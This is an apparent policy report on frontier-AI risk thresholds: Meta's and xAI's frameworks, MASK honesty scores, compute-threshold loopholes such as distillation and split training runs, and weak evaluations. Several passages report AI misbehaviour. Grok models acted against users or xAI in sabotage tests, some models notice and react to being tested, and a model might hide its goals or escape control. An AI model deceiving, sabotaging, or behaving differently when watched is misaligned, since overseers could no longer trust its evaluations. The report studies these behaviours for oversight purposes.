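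The earlier version, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Suppose a rival has released a model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and Meta then builds one that is equally good at it. Meta's model wouldn't uniquely enable the attack, because attackers could already use the rival's. If Meta had finished first, the same model would have met the threshold. The result depended on the order of release, as the duties in the 2023 White House commitments could, and each dangerous release by one company made later models less likely to meet the threshold.

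Meta's old definition of "frontier AI" had the same weakness, because it covered only models that exceeded the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. A model that equalled them fell outside the policy. A model now counts if it is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or about as capable as one Meta has already found dangerous. A model also counts if it is trained with at least 10^26 operations.

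Meta has mostly replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", which it defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. A model can be a material factor in an attack even if another model would have worked equally well. At the same time, Meta made the consequences of each rating less strict.

| Rating | Measure in the 2025 version | Measure since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
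| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

The change is smaller than the labels suggest. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* said that under the earlier rule, Meta would stop development only if it couldn't mitigate the risk. Under the new rule, Meta may continue developing a Critical model once it has safeguards that bring the risk down to Moderate. More models can now receive the higher ratings, but the new rule doesn't list stopping development as the measure for any rating.

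Rivals' models can still affect the label Meta gives its own. Meta labels a model Critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned release. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's would probably be only High, unless developing it further was itself dangerous. Meta could keep developing a High model but still couldn't release it without adequate safeguards.

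Meta may run uplift studies, which compare people who use the new model with a control group. In its glossary, Meta gives the control group textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If those models already help a great deal, the new one will show little uplift, even if it is very dangerous compared with having no AI at all. This conflicts with the "net new" criterion, whose baseline leaves out general-purpose AI. Meta could resolve the conflict by adding a second control group without AI.

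### Meta's numerical tests

Meta also publishes some figures for deciding when a model needs closer study. For two of the cyber outcomes, it first tests the model on simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. If the rate is 75 percent or higher in any category, the model is provisionally High, and Meta won't deploy it as planned before finishing harder tests.

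Counting ten attempts makes the first test quite sensitive. If a model has a 13 percent chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

A model that fails nearly seven times out of eight can therefore reach the threshold. Meta's examples of a High result on the harder tests include breaking into a realistic company network without setting off standard alarms and producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

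Meta's figures for safeguards are less demanding. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, Meta's example minimums are 80 percent safe answers normally and 40 percent when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards. A model could meet the second minimum and still give unsafe answers to three in five of those requests. Meta says it may raise the figures for more capable models.

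### xAI's two cut-offs

xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, went furthest in using numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) gave an example limit of 15 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures practical laboratory knowledge and on which expert virologists average 22.1 percent. Grok 4, released that July, scored 55 percent. If xAI had kept the example as a limit on ability, Grok 4 would have far exceeded it.

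The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, had no such limit. It allowed xAI to deploy a model that met two other conditions:

- the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry;
- it lied in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced it in December, kept both figures and added that the document complied with California's new law.

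The MASK condition was xAI's only numerical limit for loss of control. In MASK, testers ask the model a question in a setting that gives it a reason to lie, then ask neutrally to find out what it believes, and compare the answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, the first answer counts as a lie.

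A week after publishing the cut-offs, xAI announced a model that failed one of them. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that Grok Code Fast 1 lied in 71.9 percent of cases. xAI explained that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that people would use it mainly for programming. Those are fair reasons to think the risk was low, but xAI's rule had no exception for weak or specialised models. Outsiders could see the breach only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

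### Whether MASK measures loss of control

xAI's reasoning was that a tendency to deceive raises the risk of losing control of a model. People do find it harder to supervise a model that lies to them. But MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie because its instructions push it to, as the zoo example shows. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that this has little to do with whether a model would pursue goals of its own. A model with hidden goals might answer every MASK question honestly in order to win its developers' trust.

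The post also calls a limit of 50 percent far too high, and points out that a model can stay below it without being honest, since evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, for instance, lied in 63 percent of cases, was honest in 14 percent, and evaded or had no clear belief in the rest. Meta now gives "at least 40% on MASK" as one of its example criteria. If the 40 percent refers to honest answers, Meta's criterion is stricter about evasion than xAI's was, but could still allow a model to lie in up to 60 percent of cases.

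xAI had more relevant evidence for which it set no limit. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reported scenarios designed to tempt the model into sabotage. Grok 4.20 acted against the user in 14 percent of them and against xAI in 4 percent, down from 23 and 12 percent for Grok 4. Even these results have a weakness, because the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9 percent of scenarios, and xAI couldn't rule out that it noticed in others without saying so.

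The MASK scores themselves are hard to compare over time, because xAI changed the test.

| Model | Version of the test | Cases in which the model lied |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 | Modified MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains that MASK-Rectified no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. That is probably a better definition of lying, since a model acting as a zoo's marketing assistant may not be trying to deceive anyone. But the fall from 27 percent to under 2 percent doesn't show how much more honest the models became. A limit of 50 percent would also mean something quite different on the new test, so a fixed score needs a fixed test and a fixed way of marking it.

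The limit on restricted questions had a similar problem, because a score below 1 in 20 on a prepared set of questions doesn't show that the safeguards will withstand a determined attacker. Someone who finds one reliable way around them can use it every time. Grok 4.20 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's chat test, but it complied with 30 percent of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, which tests whether models acting as agents will carry out fraud, cybercrime and harassment.

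### Thresholds without published figures

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains neither cut-off. xAI now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, after reviewing "risk tiers" that the public document doesn't set out. The new text follows the EU's Code of Practice closely and gives no reason for dropping the numbers. With the figures still in its framework, another release like Grok Code Fast 1 could have put xAI in breach of California's law. That gave the company an incentive to remove them, whether or not it was the reason.

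Six weeks later, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's "safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". The model scored 67.4 percent on the VCT, three times the experts' average given in the 2025 draft and more than four times the draft's example limit. Nobody can tell from the public framework what score would have been too high. xAI may have a higher threshold in the version it gives regulators, or may combine several tests.

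### Who decides, how early, and who can check

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The company, with no decision-maker named |
| Warning before a threshold | Alert thresholds, and lower levels for some risks | Simple tests that lead to harder ones | No separate warning level in the public text |
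| Figures in the current framework | None for capability | Several, mostly as examples | None |

At all three companies, the developer's own employees decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Meta at least names the officers responsible, so a regulator would know whom to question. A review of the latest Google policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

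Google DeepMind's design should give the most warning, because its alert thresholds allow for progress between assessments. However, the company can change the settings that determine how much warning they give in practice. Meta also runs simple tests early, but mainly to decide which models need closer study, and it could find in the same round of testing that a model is already dangerous.

Of the current designs, Meta's is the easiest for outsiders to check. Researchers with access to a model could run public benchmarks such as MASK and compare the results with Meta's figures, though they couldn't repeat tests that Meta keeps private or that need a version without safeguards. xAI's old cut-offs were even simpler to check, but passing them was weak evidence of safety. According to METR's survey, xAI and the start-up Magic rely on benchmarks, so most developers have chosen thresholds that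 describe the danger better but are harder to verify.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. It moved xAI down from fourth to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The index covers six areas, including governance and technical research, so the rankings reflect more than the companies' capability thresholds.

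## Staying under a threshold through training choices, test results or naming

A model can fall below a threshold without anyone intending it, because developers usually decide how to train, test and name a model based on cost, time or marketing. Some of these decisions are public. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that its largest model was "not a frontier model". Researchers have described ways to get under a compute threshold on purpose, but there is no public evidence that any developer has used them for that purpose.

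### Distillation

In distillation, a developer uses an existing model (the teacher) to generate a large amount of text, then trains a new, usually smaller model (the student) to imitate that text. The student learns from worked answers instead of raw internet text, so it needs fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Much of the computation behind those answers went into training the teacher.

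Suppose a company trains a trillion-parameter teacher model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher generates 3 trillion tokens, and the company trains a 30-billion-parameter student model on them. The student's total compute depends on what the rule counts.

| What the rule includes | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus writing the text | 6.5 × 10^24 |
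| The same, plus training the teacher | 2.1 × 10^26 |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the middle figure applies if the text stays private. The student model is therefore below the 10^25 threshold, even though its teacher is at twenty times the threshold.

A distilled model may be much weaker than its teacher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites an experiment in which the best distilled models used 60 percent less compute to match ordinary ones. It also lists a model distilled from a version of Llama 2 using 50 times less compute, but that ratio doesn't show that the two were equally capable.

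Training on other models' output is a normal engineering practice. Anthropic states that it trained Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models, and nothing suggests that it did so to stay under a threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when they count compute for distilled models. Multiplying the example student's own training compute by ten gives 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold. The saving was only 2.5-fold for the models in the experiment, so a tenfold multiplier would be four times too high for them. Counting the teacher's training compute would put the example student over the threshold, but it would do the same to a hobbyist's tiny model trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers. New York's legislators tried a cost threshold for distilled models and then dropped it.

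Companies can also make it harder for others to distil their models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 sends certain distillation requests to a weaker model. This may slow a rival, but it doesn't affect a company that distils its own model.

### Splitting and merging

A developer can spread a training run over several data centres or cloud companies. Each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data and occasionally exchanges updates with the others. This makes the run harder to detect, because each cloud company sees only part of it. It doesn't take a model below the EU, California or New York thresholds, because the total number of operations doesn't fall.

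*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run to escape oversight, and leaves open how likely anyone is to attempt it. The technique works. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a model built over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Developers also split runs for ordinary reasons. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to use several clusters because no single one offered enough compute.

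Cloud companies could check customers' identities and look for related accounts, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* finds that work on these checks is progressing too slowly. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses stronger measures for a system in which governments restrain dangerous training. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive, and skilled developers might disguise the transfers. Internet providers would also have less traffic to detect if sites synchronised rarely.

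A developer can also split a project into stages. Biden's 2023 order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold, so a developer might have been able to stay under it by training a model to just below 10^26 operations and then continuing to train it under another name. California and New York have since closed this gap by counting later training towards the total.

Pistillo and Villalobos thought it impractical to track all fine-tuning. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. They would count fine-tuning only once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. To get this figure, they looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. They put the random variation in loss at about 1 percent, so they required a 2 percent improvement. A published scaling law with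 an exponent of 0.15 then gives:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4 percent more compute

That calculation assumes that fine-tuning adds ability at the same rate as pretraining. Reinforcement learning can add it much faster, so a developer could greatly improve a model while staying under the 15 percent limit.

Merging combines the parameters of separately trained models. A developer might pretrain a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, make four copies and train each on a different subject with another 2 × 10^24. Because the copies share a base, averaging their parameters can produce a model with some of the abilities of each. Each copy took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, including the base, while the merged model took 1.4 × 10^25. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer has to count the compute used for all the copies, so the merged model is above the EU threshold. California's and New York's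 laws don't mention merging, so a developer could argue that only the compute used for one copy counts.

There is no public evidence of a developer merging models to avoid a threshold. The EU's solution requires developers to record which earlier models each model was made from. This is easy for a company that trained all the copies itself, but much harder for someone who merges downloaded models whose creators never published how much training compute they used.

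### Undisclosed figures

Outsiders can seldom check these totals because the leading companies rarely publish them. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a blog post about that model's release, includes a later note that Anthropic had been in touch to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The note is useful, but it relies on Anthropic's own statement.

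The EU's notification duty solves only part of this problem, because a company that keeps its model just below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to send the Commission anything. The EU could require companies to report only the amount of compute used once a model reaches a lower level, such as a third of the threshold. Regulators would then see which models fall just short of the threshold, but smaller companies would have to file more reports and officials would have more commercial secrets to protect.

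### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it very likely took less compute to train. The estimate covers the final training run, not the experiments before it.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the training that followed. Then they found ways to teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, which according to Epoch AI could reduce the pretraining needed for the same performance about tenfold. In Epoch's illustration, a company could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training to match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. The total falls from $202 million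 to $22 million. Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would exclude the later training because it costs only 10 percent as much as the pretraining. Including it wouldn't help much either, because it adds only $2 million to the total.

Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice to these high returns, competition from other laboratories, and the time and experiments needed to apply the new methods to a larger model. It doesn't mention legal thresholds. No US rule in force in August 2025 attached duties to 10^26 operations, since Trump had revoked Biden's order and California had not yet enacted SB 53. Ordinary engineering lowered the operation count in this case, and there is no evidence that OpenAI was trying to stay under a threshold.

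California's definition of a frontier model, which has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, could still have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model. Outside estimates cited by Interconnects put GPT-4.5 at about ten times GPT-4's compute. EU officials considered GPT-4 to be above 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have been above 10^26. GPT-5 could have been above or below that threshold.

Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute again once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods at a larger scale. If so, the mismatch is temporary, but it could return with the next efficient method. A test based on a company's spending would have been steadier, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. But a regulator using that test would have to examine all of a company's models, including harmless ones.

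### Weak, saturated and late tests

A capability test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and better elicitation might reveal more. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's results as a lower bound, because more fine-tuning, longer attempts or different supporting software could bring out unseen abilities. METR, an outside evaluator, had seven days with an earlier version of the model and ran it in software optimised for another OpenAI model, o1. Those conditions may have lowered the scores, though nothing suggests that OpenAI or METR wanted them low.

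Better elicitation takes time, which can conflict with a testing deadline. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, it said the delay had let staff improve their elicitation. A rule could require developers to make a minimum effort, such as using expert testers, making repeated attempts and testing a version of the model without safeguards. This would delay releases and give more people access to the most dangerous version. Smaller developers might also struggle to find qualified testers.

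Saturated tests, on which models score near the top, leave more to the developer's judgment. In September 2026 Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. Both are good reasons for doubt, but they also meant that the score didn't settle whether the model had reached the threshold.

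Developers could reduce this discretion by announcing in advance which test results would count as reaching a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached the threshold for new biological weapons, but asks what score would have changed the decision. In one exercise, the best plans scored no more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic didn't say what score would have been too high.

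Mowshowitz disputes the decision on automated research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold requires overall progress to double, not just the speed of research, so the estimate doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. But the estimate is close enough that the outcome could depend on which definition is used. Fixing a score in advance would make such decisions easier to check, but it could bind the company to a test that later turns out to be poor.

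Contamination means a model has seen test questions or answers during training. It usually raises scores, so it tends to push a model over a threshold. It can also give a developer a reason to dismiss a high score that reflects real ability. The remedy is to write new questions after the training data's cutoff date, as OpenAI did when it suspected contamination in a hacking test of GPT-6 Astra. Someone has to keep paying for new questions, and outsiders can't repeat the test if the questions stay secret.

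Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which, as OpenAI acknowledges for Astra, limits what the results can show.

The timing of a test also matters, because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. Interconnects guesses, based partly on the age of GPT-4.5's training data, that the model finished training well before its release and that OpenAI was already using it to help train other models. If a company tests a model only just before release, the model could speed up the company's research or escape the company's control before anyone has measured what it can do.

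In the GPT-4.5 system card, METR warns that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a fully trained model, and suggests testing during development as well. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout GPT-4.5's training. For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before internal deployment. Such checks slow research, and the company has to decide which of the many versions produced during training are different enough to test again.

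### "Not a frontier model"

The first system card for GPT-4.5, dated 27 February 2025, contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM". Interconnects pointed out that the updated card linked from the launch announcement no longer included this sentence, and argued that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model.

OpenAI justified the statement in the original card by saying that GPT-4.5 had no new frontier capabilities and did worse than o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most tests of dangerous abilities. The statement was reasonable by that standard but wrong by size, and the model would probably have qualified under a 10^26 threshold. The sentence's removal is documented, but there is no evidence that OpenAI wrote or deleted it to avoid a duty. OpenAI tested the model for dangerous capabilities, rated its overall risk Medium and published the results.

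OpenAI used the same description to explain why it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025). Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports the company's reasoning that o3 and o4-mini outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI decided for itself what the label meant, as it later did with the disputed sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex.

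OpenAI's argument has some support in the White House commitments of 2023, which called for reports only on models more powerful overall than any already released. But a model can be less capable than the leading models and also easier to misuse. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT the following month, VentureBeat reported that it had scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to attempts to get around safeguards. GPT-4.5 had scored 0.34. If OpenAI ran the test in the same way for both, GPT-4.1, which had no system card, was less resistant to such attempts than GPT-4.5.

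A legal definition such as California's stops companies from choosing their own meaning of "frontier", but it has the same errors as other compute thresholds. Requiring a safety report for every major release would avoid the argument over labels. Companies would have to do more work on minor models, although a short report explaining what has changed might be enough for many of them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "preview" label

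Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was behind the frontier. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, conclude that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had also promised to be open about how it assessed its models' risks.

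Google called the release a "preview". It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release. The reason for the delay isn't documented, but the policy expert Kevin Bankston suggested to Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding results until all users had access.

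In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI (2025) published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models. It later told *Time* magazine that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release.

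The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and disclose which outside testers examined a model and when. The first change would stop a company from delaying its duties by calling a public release a preview. It would also make small public trials harder to run, because the company would have to finish its report before it had learned from early users. A fixed schedule might lead to hurried, thin reports unless the rule also specified what they must contain.

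### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. Anthropic openly states that the two share a model, so there is no sign that it chose two names to avoid a rule.

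The two names don't affect whether the model meets a compute threshold, because Anthropic trained only one model. But the two versions could score differently on a capability test. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that in the previous pair, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. With the same gap, if a rule set a threshold at 80 and Mythos scored 82, Fable would score about 77 and would not receive the label.

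A test of Fable 5 may partly measure a different model. Anthropic explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on certain topics to Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but a dangerous-capability test would contain a much higher share of such queries, so its result could largely reflect the weaker Opus 4.8.

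This is a reason to classify the underlying model, preferably without safeguards. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Fable's filters, and the Fable 5 episode in June showed that users might also get around them.

But a test of the model alone can miss risks in the product. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model that the safeguards had switched to. A regulator who examined only the underlying model would not have found that weakness.

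GPT-5 raises the opposite problem, because one name covers several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, with smaller versions used once users reach their limits. If a company trained two such models separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each, neither would reach the 10^26 threshold, even though customers would use both as one product. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose this design for legal reasons, and it said it planned to combine the models.

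A rule could use the underlying model to decide which safety duties apply and the finished product to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Anthropic does something similar in its testing, using Mythos to measure ability and Fable to measure what ordinary users experience, and noting which one it used. A regulator taking this approach would need two sets of tests and a record of which models each product name covers. Companies would have to update that record whenever they changed a fallback model or router. A well-protected public product would still carry the label of the most dangerous model inside it.

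## The same models under every rule

This section applies each rule to the same six models to show where the results differ: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, the protein model ESM3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra. The models vary widely in size, purpose and age and aren't a representative sample. The comparison ignores release dates and transition periods, and treats Biden's revoked order as still in force.

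### Training compute of the six models

Four of the six classifications depend on training compute, which some developers disclose and others don't.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Disclosed or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Calculated from disclosed figures |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from disclosed figures |
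| ESM3, largest version | June 2024 | 1.07 × 10^24 | Disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Estimated, "speculative" |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | No figure | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Probably above 10^26 | Estimated from the number of chips |

DeepSeek (2024) reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. The usual formula should therefore include only the active parameters:

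6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly put V3 far above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The hardware figures confirm the lower total. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, on a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The lower total works out to about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. By that estimate, each chip would have run at about 37 percent of its peak speed, which is plausible. To reach the higher total, each chip would have had to run several times faster than its peak.

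DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to generate data for V3's later training, and the EU's cumulative total includes that computation if the data is private. The added computation is very unlikely to have brought the total to 10^25. If the R1 model was as large as V3, it would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens to do so, six times as many as V3's pretraining used.

Epoch AI thinks training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It bases this estimate mainly on the model's size relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute it also had to estimate.

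OpenAI's system card for Astra gives no compute figure, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 would perform 10^26 operations in about 31 days. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. A run that long on 100,000 H100-speed chips would reach about 3 × 10^26 operations, and Astra's chips are newer and faster.

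That makes it likely that Astra is above 10^26, but Brockman didn't say how long OpenAI used all the chips. He also said that much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, and some of that may have been testing, which the EU's method doesn't count.

### The classification

In this table, "unknown" means the criterion is secret. "Unclear" means the criterion is public but the developer hasn't published the figure needed to apply it.

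| Model | EU GPAI model | EU systemic risk | 2023 US order: report due | June 2026 US order: covered | California and New York: frontier model | Developer's own level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Yes, presumed | No | Unknown | No | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Not presumed | No | Unknown | No | None |
| ESM3 | Probably not | No | Yes | Unknown | No | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Yes, presumed (estimate) | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear | ASL-3 safeguards |
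| GPT-5.3-Codex | Very probably | Probably | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear | High for cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes, presumed (estimate) | Probably | Unknown | Probably | Critical for cybersecurity |

**ESM3 in the EU.** ESM3 is not a GPAI model under the Commission's test, although its training used more than ten times the test's compute threshold and its developers call it a language model. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes its output as protein sequences, structures and functions. The model represents functions as keywords, which are text of a sort but hardly a language. It also works only on proteins, much as the weather models in the Commission's examples work only on weather. The systemic-risk tier contains only GPAI models, so ESM3 can't be in it. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of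 input and output, but this matters only for general models that also handle them.

**DeepSeek-V3 and systemic risk.** V3 used a third of the compute that creates the presumption, so it could be in the tier only because of its capabilities or by designation. DeepSeek reports that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored 59.1 percent on GPQA-diamond and 75.9 percent on MMLU-Pro. With those scores, V3 would have needed to average only about 55 percent on the mathematics and programming tests to count as having high-impact capabilities under the formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, with GPT-4o as the reference model. V3 could almost certainly have reached that average, since DeepSeek reports that it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on one mathematics benchmark and outperformed other models on coding competitions.

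The legal standard is relative to the most advanced models, however, so the date matters. There was a good case for placing V3 in the tier when DeepSeek released it, but by August 2025, when the tier's duties began, o3 was well ahead of GPT-4o. The Commission would have a stronger case for including R1, which it treats as part of the same model as V3. R1's reinforcement learning also counts towards the cumulative total, but DeepSeek would have had to use twice V3's pretraining compute on it to reach 10^25.

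**Claude Opus 4 and 10^26.** Epoch AI's estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute puts the model above the EU threshold, since even the bottom of the range is five times that threshold. The estimate doesn't show whether the model crosses the states' 10^26 threshold, which falls inside the range.

**GPT-5.3-Codex** must exceed 10^23 FLOP, because a training run of that size costs so little for a leading OpenAI model. The company could argue that a coding model is too narrow to be a GPAI model, but this one also attacked simulated networks in tests, which takes more than writing code. It probably exceeds 10^25 FLOP too, because OpenAI's leading models build on large base models, which is the reason Epoch AI gave for o1 and o3.

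It is much harder to say whether GPT-5.3-Codex is above 10^26. Outsiders disagree even about GPT-4.5. Some estimate that it used ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2 × 10^26, but Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25. GPT-5 then used less compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up the training that follows pretraining tenfold every four months. If that training began at a tenth of the pretraining compute and grew at this rate for the six months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, total compute would have risen nearly fourfold, with most of it used outside pretraining. Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the training behind GPT-5.3-Codex grew at this rate.

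**The June 2026 order.** The criterion is secret, but some guesses are fairly safe. ESM3 can't attack computers, so it is hard to see how it could qualify. If GPT-5.6 was the "covered model" whose partners officials were clearing in June, Astra must be covered too, because it is much better at hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex came out four months before the order, and the framework mainly covers access before release, so officials may never have had a reason to classify it. They could test Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 without asking anyone, since both can be downloaded. These guesses could go out of date if the threshold changes, since agencies have to "develop and maintain" the tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

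**The developers' own levels.** "None" means that the developer assigned the model no risk level, not that it tested the model and found it safe. Meta released Llama 3.1 seven months before it had a policy with risk ratings. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 has no section on dangerous capabilities. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* includes a promise to evaluate models' risks before public release but gives no levels.

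Of the three existing ratings, only Astra's is based on a finding that the model had reached the threshold. The other two are based on the developers' uncertainty about whether their models had reached it.

### South Korea's threshold

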